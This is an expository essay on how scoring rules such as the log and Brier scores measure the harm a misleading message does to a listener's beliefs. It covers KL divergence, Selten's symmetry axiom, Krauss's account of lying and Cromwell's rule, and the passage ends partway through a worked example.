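# Unbounded logarithmic penalties for near-certain false beliefs

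## How a message can be scored by what it does to belief

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability against the truth. Meteorologists first used such rules to judge weather forecasts, and economists later used them to elicit people's honest opinions and statisticians to fit models to data. Philosophers use them to measure how far a person's beliefs are from the truth, so the rules can also be used to measure the harm a false or slanted message does to whoever hears it. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty grows without limit as the probability a person gives to a true claim approaches zero, and at zero it is infinite. By this measure, a message that leaves its hearer certain of a falsehood does infinite harm. Some other rules have a maximum penalty.

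Suppose a storm last night washed away the footbridge on a hiker's route. She suspects this, and her credence that the bridge is gone, meaning the probability from 0 to 1 that she gives it, is 0.8. At the trailhead a man tells her that he crossed the bridge an hour ago. She half trusts him, and her credence falls to 0.2. She is now further from the truth than she was before she met him, whether or not she believes outright that the bridge is standing.

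### The log score and the Brier score

To say how much further, one needs a scoring rule. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the credence that a person gives to what is true. For someone with credence q in a true claim:

log loss = −ln q

The hiker's log loss is 0.22 before the message and 1.61 after it. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

The Brier score is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For a true claim:

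Brier loss = (1 − q)²

The hiker's Brier loss goes from 0.04 to 0.64. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains the idea behind this score, which is that the ideal credence is 1 in a truth and 0 in a falsehood, and a credence is better the closer it is to the ideal. With three or more possible states of the world, the Brier score adds up the squared distances for all of them, and the worst total is 2. The log score still depends only on the credence in the true state.

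Both formulas give losses, so a higher number is worse. Some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write the same rules as rewards, with the signs reversed.

The misleadingness of a message is the listener's loss after hearing it minus her loss before. The man at the trailhead misled the hiker by 1.39 nats on the log score and by 0.60 on the Brier score. If he had told her the truth and raised her credence in it, both figures would have been negative. The two figures can't be compared directly because the scales differ. Log loss has no upper limit, while Brier loss for a single claim can't exceed 1, so 0.60 is more than half the largest possible increase.

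### Why a rule should be proper

Plenty of formulas grow with distance from the truth, and some of them make bad measures. Suppose that someone has credence p in a claim and asks what loss she should expect from holding some credence q instead. The answer is

p × (loss of q if the claim is true) + (1 − p) × (loss of q if it is false)

A rule is proper if no other q gives a lower expected loss than q = p, and strictly proper if every other q gives a higher one. If p is 0.7, her own credence has an expected loss of 0.611 under the log score, while a bolder 0.9 has 0.765. Under the Brier score the figures are 0.21 and 0.25. Both rules are strictly proper. A rule that uses the plain distance between credence and truth value, instead of the squared distance, is not proper. Under that rule her own 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 and complete certainty has only 0.30, so she would expect to do better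 by exaggerating. A rule can also be proper without being strictly proper. If the loss is 1 for a credence on the wrong side of one half, 0 for one on the right side and 0.5 for one at exactly one half, then every credence above one half has the same expected loss as 0.7.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the concern with exaggeration to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that forecasters could not game by reporting dishonestly, and credits the log score to Good in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a further argument for strict propriety to James Joyce. If a rule is not strictly proper, a person with some coherent set of credences will expect a different set to score at least as well, and could rationally switch to it. Yet Joyce argues that for any coherent set of credences, there is some body of evidence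 to which it is the only rational response. The argument has critics, and it does not settle the choice between the log and Brier scores, because both are strictly proper.

That choice matters even for people who are never certain of anything. Any proper rule ranks a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data comes in, and misled listeners are by definition imperfect forecasters.

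### Kullback-Leibler divergence and the log score

In the example with p = 0.7, moving to 0.9 raised the expected log loss by 0.765 − 0.611 = 0.154. That excess is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the right distribution over the possible states s, and Q is the one that somebody holds, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) ln [P(s) / Q(s)]

With P = (0.7, 0.3) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the sum again comes to 0.154. Statisticians call this excess the regret of a score, and *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) gives KL divergence, the regret of the log score, as the standard example. The regret of the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.21 = 0.04, the squared distance between 0.7 and 0.9.

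KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping P and Q in the example changes the result to 0.116. The divergence is infinite whenever a state has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q, because the fraction then has a zero denominator.

In a case like the hiker's the state of the bridge is settled, so the right distribution puts probability 1 on the true state t and 0 on everything else. Terms with P(s) = 0 count as zero, and the formula collapses:

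D(P‖Q) = 1 × ln [1 / Q(t)] + 0

D(P‖Q) = −ln Q(t)

The last expression is the log score. Anyone who measures a listener's error by KL divergence from the truth therefore uses the log score, intentionally or not, including its infinite loss when the listener assigns zero probability to the truth.

### From information to misleading signals

These tools entered the theory of deception through the study of signals. The setting is a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Skyrms (2008), in a draft of his 2010 book *Signals*, proposed measuring the information in a signal by how far it changes the probabilities of the states, using a measure from Solomon Kullback's work. He wanted his theory to cover bacteria and fireflies as well as people, so he wrote about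 the probabilities of states without referring to minds.

His KL divergence runs from the probabilities after the signal to those before it, so it measures how far the signal moves belief. The man at the trailhead moved the hiker from 0.8 to 0.2, which comes to 0.83 nats of information. A truthful ranger who moved her from 0.2 to 0.8 would have supplied the same amount. The measure also stays finite when a signal lowers a probability to zero. If the man had convinced her completely, he would have supplied 1.61 nats, while her log loss would have been infinite.

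Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, suggested measuring a signal's distance from the truth instead. If a signal leaves the probabilities of three states at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second state is the actual one, the signal is one bit, or 0.69 nats, from the truth. He noted that this distance has no upper bound. Skyrms already had a closely related measure, which Martínez sets out in *Deception as Cooperation*. The information a signal carries in favour of a particular state is the logarithm of that state's probability after the signal minus the logarithm of its probability before. For the true state, this equals misleadingness on the log score with the sign reversed.

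Skyrms, however, used a looser test to decide which signals mislead. On his account, a signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Such signals are deceptive if the sender also sends them systematically and gains by them at the receiver's expense. Fallis and Lewis (2019), in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general picture but reject the test. If a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups and you lift the third and find nothing, your probabilities go from a third each to a half, a half and zero. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has risen, so you have been misled by Skyrms's test, even though you have plainly learned something.

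They also describe two signals that are each misleading by Skyrms's test but not misleading when taken together. The first of three states is true, and each starts with a probability of 1/3. One signal moves the probabilities to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, which is misleading because the second state, which is false, has become more probable. A further signal moves them to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which is misleading because the third state, also false, has become more probable. Together the signals are not misleading, since they raise the probability of the true state and lower that of both false ones. This problem does not arise if a misleading signal is defined as one that makes the probabilities less accurate. Neither signal is then misleading, because the loss falls at each step, from 1.10 to 0.92 to 0.69 on the log score and from 0.67 to 0.56 to 0.38 on the Brier score.

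Fallis and Lewis do not choose between measures of accuracy. They observe that the log score would have been the natural one for Skyrms, who used KL divergence, and that it yields a simple criterion: a signal misleads exactly when it lowers the probability of the true state. They also list defenders of the log score and of the Brier score, which they had attacked in an earlier paper, but they remain neutral because their argument does not depend on the choice. Their neutrality is justified when there are only two possible states, at least about whether accuracy rises or falls. If the truth loses probability, the only falsehood gains it, and every reasonable measure shows a loss of accuracy.

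With more than two possible states, whether a message improves or worsens a belief can depend on the scoring rule. Zack M. Davis uses the log score to measure accuracy in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and a reader replied with a counterexample. Someone is looking for an object that may lie north, east, south or west, each with probability 1/4. She asks a witness, knowing that two thirds of witnesses help and the rest send people the opposite way. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says "south", so she now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north 1/3. Her log loss falls from 1.39 to 1.10 because she gives the true location a higher probability than before. But her Brier loss rises from 0.75 to 0.89, and she walks south, away from the object. The reader argued that people act on all their probabilities, and the log score does seem to miss the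 harm here.

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, applies the same idea to human liars. He uses "epistemic damage" to mean the increase in inaccuracy that a dupe suffers by trusting a liar, which is the same thing as misleadingness. Expected epistemic damage is the increase the liar expects given her own credences, and Krauss holds that a liar is more to blame the more of it she expects. He therefore replaces the usual requirement that a liar disbelieve what she asserts with the requirement that she expect her hearer to become less accurate if he trusts her. In his example, a speaker whose credence in a claim is 0.51 asserts it flatly, raising her hearer's credence from 0.5 to 0.8. She thinks the claim slightly more likely true than false, yet she expects to do damage because 0.8 is much further from her own credence than 0.5 was.

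Krauss leaves the scoring rule open. He says he needs only the widely shared assumption that accuracy improves as a credence approaches the truth value, but he also assumes that people should expect their own credences to be the most accurate. The second assumption matters because under the plain-distance rule, which satisfies only the first, the speaker in his example expects a tiny benefit, with the loss falling from 0.500 to 0.494. Under a strictly proper rule, the speaker expects the damage Krauss describes, which is 0.21 nats on the log score and 0.08 on the Brier score.

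### Where the choice of rule starts to matter

A theorist of deception can therefore often leave the scoring rule unspecified when credences are moderate, but she has to specify it when they are near zero. Suppose the man at the trailhead is more persuasive, and the hiker's credence in the truth falls further below its initial 0.8.

| Credence after the message | Misleadingness, log score | Misleadingness, Brier score |
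|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.6000 |
| 0.01 | 4.38 | 0.9401 |
| 0.0001 | 8.99 | 0.9598 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.9600 |

Between the second row and the third, the log score doubles and the Brier score barely changes. The last step, from one chance in ten thousand to none, adds 0.0002 to the Brier score and an infinite amount to the log score. Gneiting and Raftery's definition of a regular scoring rule allows an infinitely bad score only for an outcome that the forecast gave probability zero. *Proper Calibeating* (2026), a mathematical paper on forecasting, excludes the log score because its loss can be infinite.

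Ordinary examples from the deception literature include signals that reduce credence in the truth to zero. In Davis's essay, a firefly approaches a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing of interest otherwise. Only mates have ever flashed the mating signal, so when the firefly sees it, its credence in the other two possibilities drops to zero. But a mutant predator sent this signal, so the firefly's log loss rises from 1.79 to infinity and its Brier loss from 1.06 to 2. Once predators have flashed the signal for many generations and the prey has adapted, seeing it gives the prey a credence of 2/3 in a mate and 1/3 in a predator. When a predator sends the signal, it now doubles the prey's credence in the truth, and it is no longer misleading by either score. Fallis and Lewis accept that consequence for the real fireflies on which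 Davis modelled his.

In Krauss's account, the choice of scoring rule can reverse the verdict on whether a speaker lied. Suppose a mechanic is 99.9% sure that a car's brakes are sound and tells the driver so. If the driver's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.9999, the mechanic expects the driver's log loss to fall from 0.693 to 0.009. If it rises to 1 instead, she expects an infinite loss, because she still allows one chance in a thousand that the brakes are bad, in which case the driver's log loss would be infinite. She then meets Krauss's condition for lying, and on his account her blame is unlimited. Under the Brier score, she expects the driver's loss to fall from 0.25 to 0.001 in the same case, so she has done nothing wrong.

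## What an unlimited penalty does to comparisons between messages

The mechanic in the last example did infinite expected harm only because the driver had no doubt left. But the log score can rank messages differently from the Brier score even when every credence is well above zero, because its penalty for a fall in credence depends on the ratio of the new credence to the old, not on the difference between them.

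### Ratios of credence

If a message moves a listener's credence in a truth from p to q, its misleadingness on the log score is

(−ln q) − (−ln p) = ln(p/q)

A message that halves her credence in the truth raises the penalty by 0.69 nats, and one that divides her credence by ten raises it by 2.30 nats, whatever her starting credence. For example, a fall from 0.5 to 0.05 adds as much to the penalty as a fall from one in a million to one in ten million.

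The same subtraction for the Brier score gives

(1 − q)² − (1 − p)² = (p − q) × (2 − p − q)

The first factor is the size of the fall and the second is never more than 2, so a fall in credence raises the Brier penalty by at most twice its own size. Going from 0.5 to 0.05 adds 0.65, while going from one in a million to one in ten million adds less than 0.000002. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), which deals with events that are almost always unlikely, likewise says that the log score responds to relative differences between forecasts and the Brier score to absolute ones.

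McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, uses a game of twenty questions to explain why one might measure error by ratios. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and you ask whether it is above 512. Either answer rules out half the numbers and doubles your credence in the right one, so ten well-chosen questions identify the number. Taking logarithms lets you add these doublings, each of which counts as one bit (0.69 nats). On this view, a person's log loss is the amount she still has to learn before she knows the truth, and a misleading message adds to that amount.

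Log losses also add up across independent claims, because the credences multiply. McCutcheon shows that Brier losses do not. Suppose it rains in both New York and Tokyo, and two forecasters treated the cities as independent. The first gave rain a probability of 1/2 in each city, and the second gave it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. If we score each city separately and add the results, the Brier losses are 0.500 and 0.484, so the second forecaster did better. If we score the four possible combinations of weather as a single question, the losses are 0.750 and 0.844, so the first did better. The log losses are 1.39 and 1.32 either way. This is an advantage when scoring a message that covers several matters, because nobody has to decide first how many claims it contains.

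### Two messages in opposite orders

The ratio property has a drawback when we compare messages whose listeners start with different credences. Suppose message A makes a listener who is undecided about a true claim nearly sure that it is false. Message B makes a listener who is already nearly sure that the claim is false even surer.

| Message | Credence before | Credence after | Misleadingness, log score | Misleadingness, Brier score |
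|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3.91 | 0.730 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.020 |

On the log score B is the worse message. On the Brier score A is worse, by a factor of about 37.

The two scores rank the credences in the table in the same order. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) shows that they must when there are only two possible outcomes. But the scores differ in how far apart they place these credences. Misleadingness is a difference between two losses, so it depends on which score is used, as does any total over several listeners.

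Messages A and B are about equally persuasive. A moves the odds on the truth from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 99, and B moves them from 1 to 99 down to 1 to 9,999. A listener who revises her odds by Bayes's rule would need evidence that favours the falsehood by a factor of 99 in the first case and 101 in the second. The log score penalises the two messages by roughly similar amounts. The Brier score penalises A much more, because a similar change in odds moves the listener's probability less when it is already near zero.

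Most people would probably say that A did more harm, because it created a false belief while B strengthened one that was already there. A defender of the log score can correctly reply that some decisions depend on whether a chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but B gets its higher figure whether or not any decision does. Likewise, a message that lowers a credence from one in a billion to one in a hundred billion always raises the penalty by 4.61 nats, and so also counts as worse than A.

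The same pattern holds for corrections, with the sign reversed. Raising a listener's credence in the truth from 0.0001 to 0.01 improves the log score more than raising it from 0.01 to 0.5, although only the second correction makes the listener seriously doubt the falsehood.

Bickel compared student rankings under the log and Brier scores, using data from 1,030 students who took a decision analysis exam at Stanford over five years. The exam had 15 questions with four possible answers each, and students gave a probability to every answer. For total marks, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.991, though on one question a tenth of the students would have dropped at least 21% in rank under the Brier score. But unlike a listener who trusts a liar, these students knew they would be marked with the log score, so they had good reason to avoid probabilities near zero.

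### Very small credences and exact zeros

Although the penalty is unlimited, it grows only logarithmically, so a very small credence doesn't produce an enormous loss. McCutcheon notes that even a credence of one in a trillion in something that turns out to be true incurs a penalty of only about 40 bits. That is 27.6 nats, or seven times the penalty for message A. Suppose a message lowers the credence of 1,000 people from 0.5 to 0.4, for a total of 223 nats. A message to a single person who starts at 0.5 would have to lower her credence to about 10⁻⁹⁷ to do as much damage. Small harms to a crowd can easily outweigh a drastic harm to one listener, as long as that listener keeps some credence in the truth.

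A single credence of exactly zero in the truth makes an audience's average log loss infinite, whereas a very small positive credence adds only a finite amount. Suppose 1,000 people have heard the same broadcast, and 999 of them give the truth a credence of 0.9. If the last person gives it 0.01, the average log loss is 0.110. If she gives it one in a trillion, the average is 0.133. If she gives it zero, the average is infinite, even if the other 999 are certain of the truth.

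Real surveys contain such zeros. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) combines forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who spread their probability over ranges of possible inflation. Occasionally, inflation landed in a range to which a forecaster had given no probability. In those cases the paper moves 1% into that range, taking it in equal parts from the ranges that had some, and still uses the log score. This changes an infinite loss to 4.61 nats. Moving 0.1% instead would have produced a loss of 6.91 nats, and the forecaster's answer gives no basis for choosing between the two.

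Averaging the credences before scoring them removes the infinity, but it also nearly hides the one person who is certain of a falsehood. In the broadcast example, the average credence with one listener at zero is 0.8991, which gives a log loss of 0.106, compared with 0.105 if everybody were at 0.9.

The log score also can't rank infinite losses against each other. A broadcast that leaves one listener in a thousand at zero has the same average loss as a broadcast that leaves all thousand there, although the second is worse. The misleadingness of a second lie told to a listener already at zero is undefined, because it would be infinity minus infinity. An evaluator could count the listeners at zero first and compare finite losses only to break ties. This would rank the two broadcasts correctly, but a single listener at zero would outweigh a million listeners at one in a trillion.

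### The direction of the divergence

Someone who measures error by KL divergence also has to decide which distribution comes first. With the truth first, the divergence is the log score. With the listener's credences Q first and the truth P second, it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s) ln [Q(s) / P(s)]

P assigns every false state a probability of zero. If the listener gives any false state some credence, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The hiker's divergence was infinite when her credence in the truth was 0.8, before the man misled her, and still infinite when it was 0.2 afterwards. It would be infinite even at 0.999999. Only a listener who is fully certain of the truth has a divergence of zero. In this direction the measure is the same for a slight doubt and a complete delusion, so it is useless for comparing messages when the truth is settled. The phrase "the KL divergence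 between a belief and the truth" is therefore ambiguous unless the author says which comes first.

When the standard of comparison is a speaker's own uncertain credences, the divergence can be finite in both directions, but the two directions behave differently as the listener approaches certainty. Suppose a speaker with a credence of 0.5 lowers her listener's credence to 0.01, then 0.0001, then zero. With the speaker's credences first, the divergence rises from 1.61 to 3.91 to infinity. With the listener's first, it rises from 0.637 to 0.692 to 0.693 and never exceeds the natural logarithm of 2.

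Lukits (2021), in *Symmetry and partial belief geometry*, interprets this asymmetry as a fact about learning. Ordinary evidence can rule out the first of three possibilities and move a person from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0, 0.5, 0.5). This move takes 0.51 nats of information, with the new credences as the first argument of the divergence. The reverse move takes an infinite amount because it raises a credence from zero to 0.4.

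However, Lukits also criticizes KL divergence, proving that a change of belief can measure less when it happens in stages. On Skyrms's measure of information, the hiker's move from 0.8 to 0.2 came to 0.83 nats. If she had stopped at 0.5 on the way, the two steps would have come to 0.22 and 0.19 nats, about half as much in total. Misleadingness on the log score doesn't have this defect, because it compares each belief with the truth rather than with the previous belief. The two steps measure 0.47 and 0.92 nats, which add up to the same 1.39 as the single step.

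### Selten's two objections

The economist Reinhard Selten thought the log score's behaviour near zero was reason enough to reject it. According to Douven's *Scoring in Context*, Selten objected in 1998 that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between probabilities in some situations and not sensitive enough in others.

Selten's word for the excess is "hypersensitive". In McCutcheon's version of the definition, a score is hypersensitive if, for any distance, however small, and any loss, however large, there are two distributions within that distance of each other whose expected losses differ by at least that amount. Both distributions must give every outcome a nonzero probability, so the definition doesn't depend on probabilities of exactly zero.

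An example is easy to build. Let the true probabilities of two outcomes be 0.999 and 0.001, and let a forecaster replace the 0.001 with some smaller number x. The straight-line distance between the two distributions can't exceed 0.0015. The forecaster's expected extra log loss is roughly

0.001 × ln(0.001 / x) − 0.001

and it grows without limit as x shrinks. But x has to shrink a great deal. For an expected extra loss of 10 nats, it needs more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point.

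Selten worried about comparisons between theories that differ over remote possibilities. He argued that there is usually no good reason to call a probability 10⁻⁵ rather than 10⁻¹⁰, yet the choice can decide which theory wins. McCutcheon replies that the choice hardly matters on average. He imagines a coin that may land heads, tails or some other way, such as on its edge. If the last outcome has a true probability of 10⁻⁵ and somebody gives it 10⁻¹⁰, her expected log loss rises by only about 0.0001 nats, because she almost never incurs the large penalty. If she gave it a probability with a billion zeros, her expected loss would rise by some 23,000 nats, which McCutcheon thinks she would deserve.

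He adds that people sometimes have excellent reasons to assign exact small probabilities. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches, and the likeliest complete set of results may have a probability of one in a billion. A forecaster can reach a sensible figure by estimating the probability of each match's result and multiplying these together.

Both replies work for forecasting, and the tournament is a good answer to the idea that tiny probabilities are always guesswork. The coin example is less helpful for scoring messages. Its penalty is negligible because the evaluator multiplies it by the chance of the rare outcome. When she judges a misleading message, the truth is normally settled, so no small probability reduces the penalty. If the truth is what the listener now thinks almost impossible, the difference between a credence of 10⁻⁵ and one of 10⁻¹⁰ adds the full 11.5 nats. It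 would be very hard to establish which of the two credences a real listener holds, so the uncertainty in the estimate would be nearly three times the whole penalty for message A. Selten's objection is therefore stronger here than in the setting he wrote about.

Small ratios can still be meaningful. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares about distinguishing very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it gives an expert a reason to think carefully before stating either. The earthquake paper similarly argues that an overconfident forecast may lead to deaths if officials raise a public alarm only when a probability crosses some threshold. Both defences depend on how people will use the probabilities, so they support the log score only in some settings.

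Selten's other objection is that a forecast has infinite expected log loss if it gives zero probability to an outcome that could happen, however close its other probabilities are to the true ones. Suppose three outcomes have chances of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, and three messages leave their listeners with the following credences.

| Listener's credences | Expected extra log loss | Expected extra Brier loss |
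|---|---|---|
| 0.7005, 0.2995, 0 | infinite | 0.0000015 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | infinite | 0.78 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 3.98 | 1.52 |

The first listener has made one tiny mistake. The second has ruled out the most likely outcome but gets exactly the same log score as the first. The third expects an outcome that has a one-in-a-thousand chance, yet she scores better than both.

Selten complained that the log score makes it "an unforgivable sin" to assign zero probability to something extremely improbable that can happen. Defenders of the score agree that the penalty is this severe and think it should be. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that a forecast of 0 or 1 that fails should get the worst possible mark, because nobody can be completely certain. McCutcheon argues that a person who assigns zero probability to something true would, in theory, accept and lose any number of bets against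 it, and might sooner believe she was hallucinating than admit she was losing.

These arguments explain why a wrong zero is a serious fault in a forecaster. They apply imperfectly to messages, because a forecaster is penalized for her own zero, while a misleading message is penalized for a listener's. The threat of an infinite loss can't make the listener careful, as it may a forecaster. Even if every wrong zero is inexcusable, it doesn't follow that the first and second listeners in the table are equally badly informed, and I know of no ordinary purpose for which anyone would treat them as equals.

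### The symmetry axiom

Selten also argued for the Brier score, proving that only it and rescaled versions of it satisfy four axioms, which Douven lists. Reordering the hypotheses must not change the score, and neither must adding a hypothesis with zero probability. The score must also be strictly proper. The log score satisfies these three axioms but fails the fourth, which Selten called neutrality and others call symmetry. This axiom requires the expected extra loss from holding q when p is right to equal the expected extra loss from holding p when q is right. For the log score this extra loss is KL divergence, which can change when p and q are swapped. Bickel notes that Leonard Savage had already proved in 1971 that, for questions with two possible answers, only the Brier score is symmetric.

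Selten defended the axiom as a matter of fairness. If one of two theories is right and nobody knows which, a measure of how far the wrong one is from the truth should not favour either in advance.

The proof is short, and *The only symmetric inaccuracy measure is the Brier score* (2020) gives a version that doesn't even assume strict propriety. Let certainty cost 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong. Write I(p, i) for the loss of someone with credences p when state i is true, and E for the loss she expects by her own lights. Now compare her with somebody who is certain of state i. If the certain person is right, the extra loss from holding p is I(p, i). If p is right instead, the extra loss from being certain of i is (1 − pᵢ) − E. Symmetry makes the two equal:

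I(p, i) = 1 − pᵢ − E

Averaging both sides over the states, with the credences p as weights, gives E = ½(1 − Σpⱼ²). Putting that back into the equation gives

I(p, i) = ½(1 − 2pᵢ + Σpⱼ²)

which is half the Brier score.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison with someone who is certain, which is also where the log score violates symmetry most badly. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in a truth has a log loss of 0.22. But if 0.8 is the right credence, being certain instead has an infinite expected loss. The symmetry axiom requires these two losses to be equal, so it rules out an infinite penalty for certainty. McCutcheon concludes that anyone who thinks the log score's treatment of zeros is justified has already rejected the axiom. Selten's theorem therefore gives them no reason to change their minds, though it does show everyone else what accepting symmetry commits them to.

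The mechanic example can be used to test the symmetry axiom against intuition. In the first case, the mechanic is 99.9% sure that the brakes are sound and leaves the driver certain of it. In the second, the mechanic is certain and leaves the driver 99.9% sure. Symmetry requires the expected damage to be the same in both cases, and on the Brier score it is 0.000001 each time. Yet it seems reasonable to treat the first case as worse, because the driver has lost a doubt she had reason to keep, while the driver in the second case only has a needless doubt. On the log score, the damage is infinite in the first case and 0.001 nats in the second, a much bigger gap than the intuition supports.

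Lukits rejects the axiom on similar grounds. He argues that a measure should not be neutral between two theories when one makes much stronger claims than the other. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that the log score is not neutral in this way. Of two forecasts that miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the more uncertain one has the lower expected log loss, unless the true probability is one half. The Brier score gives both the same expected loss. The following figures are for an event with a true probability of 0.9.

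| Size of the error | Extra log loss if too confident | Extra log loss if too cautious | Extra Brier loss, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.0025 |
| 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.031 | 0.0081 |
| 0.10 | infinite | 0.037 | 0.0100 |

For small errors, the penalty for overconfidence is only about twice the penalty for caution. This asymmetry doesn't become extreme until the forecast approaches certainty.

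McCutcheon has an argument against symmetry that doesn't involve near-certainty. It compares two people, here called Pia and Quentin. Pia has a credence of 1/2 in a claim whose true probability is 1/4, and Quentin has a credence of 1/4 in an unrelated claim whose true probability is 1/2. By the symmetry axiom, they are equally far from the truth. Each then adopts the correct credence in the other's claim, and both recognize that the claims are independent. Neither has made a new mistake, so they should still be equally far from the truth when their credences are scored over the four combinations of true and false. But on the Brier score, the expected extra losses are then 0.0625 for Pia and 0.078 for Quentin. On the log score, the losses are 0.131 and 0.144 both before and after, so they were never equal and the added knowledge doesn't change them.

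A defender of the Brier score can avoid this problem by scoring each claim separately and adding the results, which keeps Pia's and Quentin's scores equal. But this is a different measure from scoring the combinations together, as the forecasts for New York and Tokyo showed.

Douven observes that the axiom applies when one probability assignment is the standard for judging another, but not when the standard is the truth of one hypothesis, which limits its use here. The footbridge is gone, and it makes no sense to reverse the case by treating the hiker's credence of 0.2 as the truth and the fact about the bridge as the error. The axiom bears more directly on accounts like Krauss's, where the speaker's own credences determine how much damage she expects to do.

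There is good reason, then, to reject the axiom, but doing so doesn't commit anyone to the log score. Lukits points out that other strictly proper scores are asymmetric too. One of them, the spherical score that Bickel and Machete also study, has a maximum loss, so a score can be asymmetric without an infinite penalty. However, the spherical score gives a better score to the more confident of two equally mistaken forecasts, which is a drawback for anyone worried about overconfidence.

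## Cromwell's rule and how a credence could reach zero

The log score's penalty is infinite only when a listener gives the truth a credence of exactly zero. Many statisticians would say she should never let a credence reach zero. The British statistician Dennis Lindley called this advice Cromwell's rule.

Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed adding Cromwell's rule to the axioms of probability. If a quantity can take only a finite number of values, none of them should have probability zero. If it varies continuously, like the height of a river, its probability density should not be zero at any value. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* summarizes a later version from one of Lindley's books, in which nobody should give an event a probability of 1 unless logic shows that it is true, or 0 unless logic shows that it is false.

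Cromwell's rule takes its name from a letter Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland in August 1650. He had camped outside Edinburgh and wanted the church to stop supporting Charles II. He asked whether everything the Assembly said agreed infallibly with the word of God, and begged its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The letter appears in a pamphlet alongside a declaration by the Army of England.

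Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* quotes Lindley's advice to decision makers to "leave a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". He says the probability can be as small as one in a million, but someone who assigns zero would be unmoved even if astronauts returned with the cheese.

### Why a zero is permanent

The proof takes one line. Let t be a claim and E some evidence to which a person gave a positive probability in advance. Bayes's theorem sets her new credence in t:

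P(t | E) = P(t) × P(E | t) / P(E)

If P(t) is zero, the right-hand side is zero for any evidence E, so later updates also leave the credence at zero. A credence of 1 also cannot change, because the opposite claim then has a credence of zero. Draper (2020), in *STAT 131*, asks students to prove both results using the example of a COVID-19 screening test. Someone who is certain in advance that a patient is uninfected will still be certain after a positive test.

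Unlike a credence of zero, a tiny credence can grow with evidence, as Cook explains with an example from the statistician Jim Berger. A drunk man says that he can predict coin tosses, and he gets ten right in a row. If you began with a credence of zero in his power, you still have zero. If you began at one in a million that he can do it without fail, each correct call doubles the odds in his favour, because the call was certain to be right if he has the power and had an even chance if he doesn't. After ten calls your credence is about one in a thousand, and after twenty slightly above one half. Cook compares the tiny credence to a sceptical mind and the zero to a closed one.

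People can also assign a probability of zero without noticing. Lindley describes a scientist who treats a long series of yes-or-no results like tosses of a fair coin. Her probabilities are coherent, but after a hundred noes in a row she still gives "yes" a probability of one half for the next result, because her model gives every bias a probability of zero, though she never decided to rule one out. If she allows for an unknown bias, she will learn from the run of noes, but she will still predict about one half when yes and no strictly alternate. Each larger model removes some zeros and leaves others. Lindley advises working with a simple model while its probability is near one and abandoning it if the data look wrong.

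The proof doesn't cover evidence that itself had a credence of zero, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, uses this gap to argue that a credence of zero need not be permanent. Other accounts of conditional probability, including Karl Popper's, do give an answer when the evidence had a credence of zero, and it can be anything from 0 to 1.

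Suppose the hiker is certain that the bridge is standing, but then reaches the river and sees a gap. If she had allowed a one-in-a-million chance of seeing a gap where there was a bridge, she gave the sight a positive credence. The formula then applies, so she must conclude that she is seeing things, and her error is permanent. Popper's account allows her to accept that the bridge is gone if she had thought such an illusion impossible, because the sight then had a credence of zero.

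### When a message produces a zero

Bayes's theorem also shows what a listener must have believed beforehand for a message to have this effect. Let t be the true state and m the message. Her credence in the truth after the message is

P(t | m) = P(t) × P(m | t) / P(m)

Misleadingness on the log score is the logarithm of her old credence in the truth divided by her new one, so P(t) cancels:

misleadingness = ln [P(m) / P(m | t)]

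Before she heard anything, she assigned probability P(m) to hearing this message and probability P(m | t) to hearing it if t, which is in fact the truth, was true. A message misleads her exactly when P(m | t) is lower than P(m).

If she gave the truth any credence to begin with, her loss can be infinite only if P(m | t) is zero, meaning she thought this message was impossible in the true state. Davis's firefly met this condition because no predator had ever flashed the mating signal. Listeners who treat a speaker as infallible meet it whenever he says something false.

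For a worked example, let the listener's credence in the truth be 0.5, and suppose she thinks that the speaker errs with probability e, whichever state is true. He says something false. Then

P(m) = 0.5 × e + 0.5 × (1 − e) = 0.5

P(m | t) = e

misleadingness = ln (0.5 / e)

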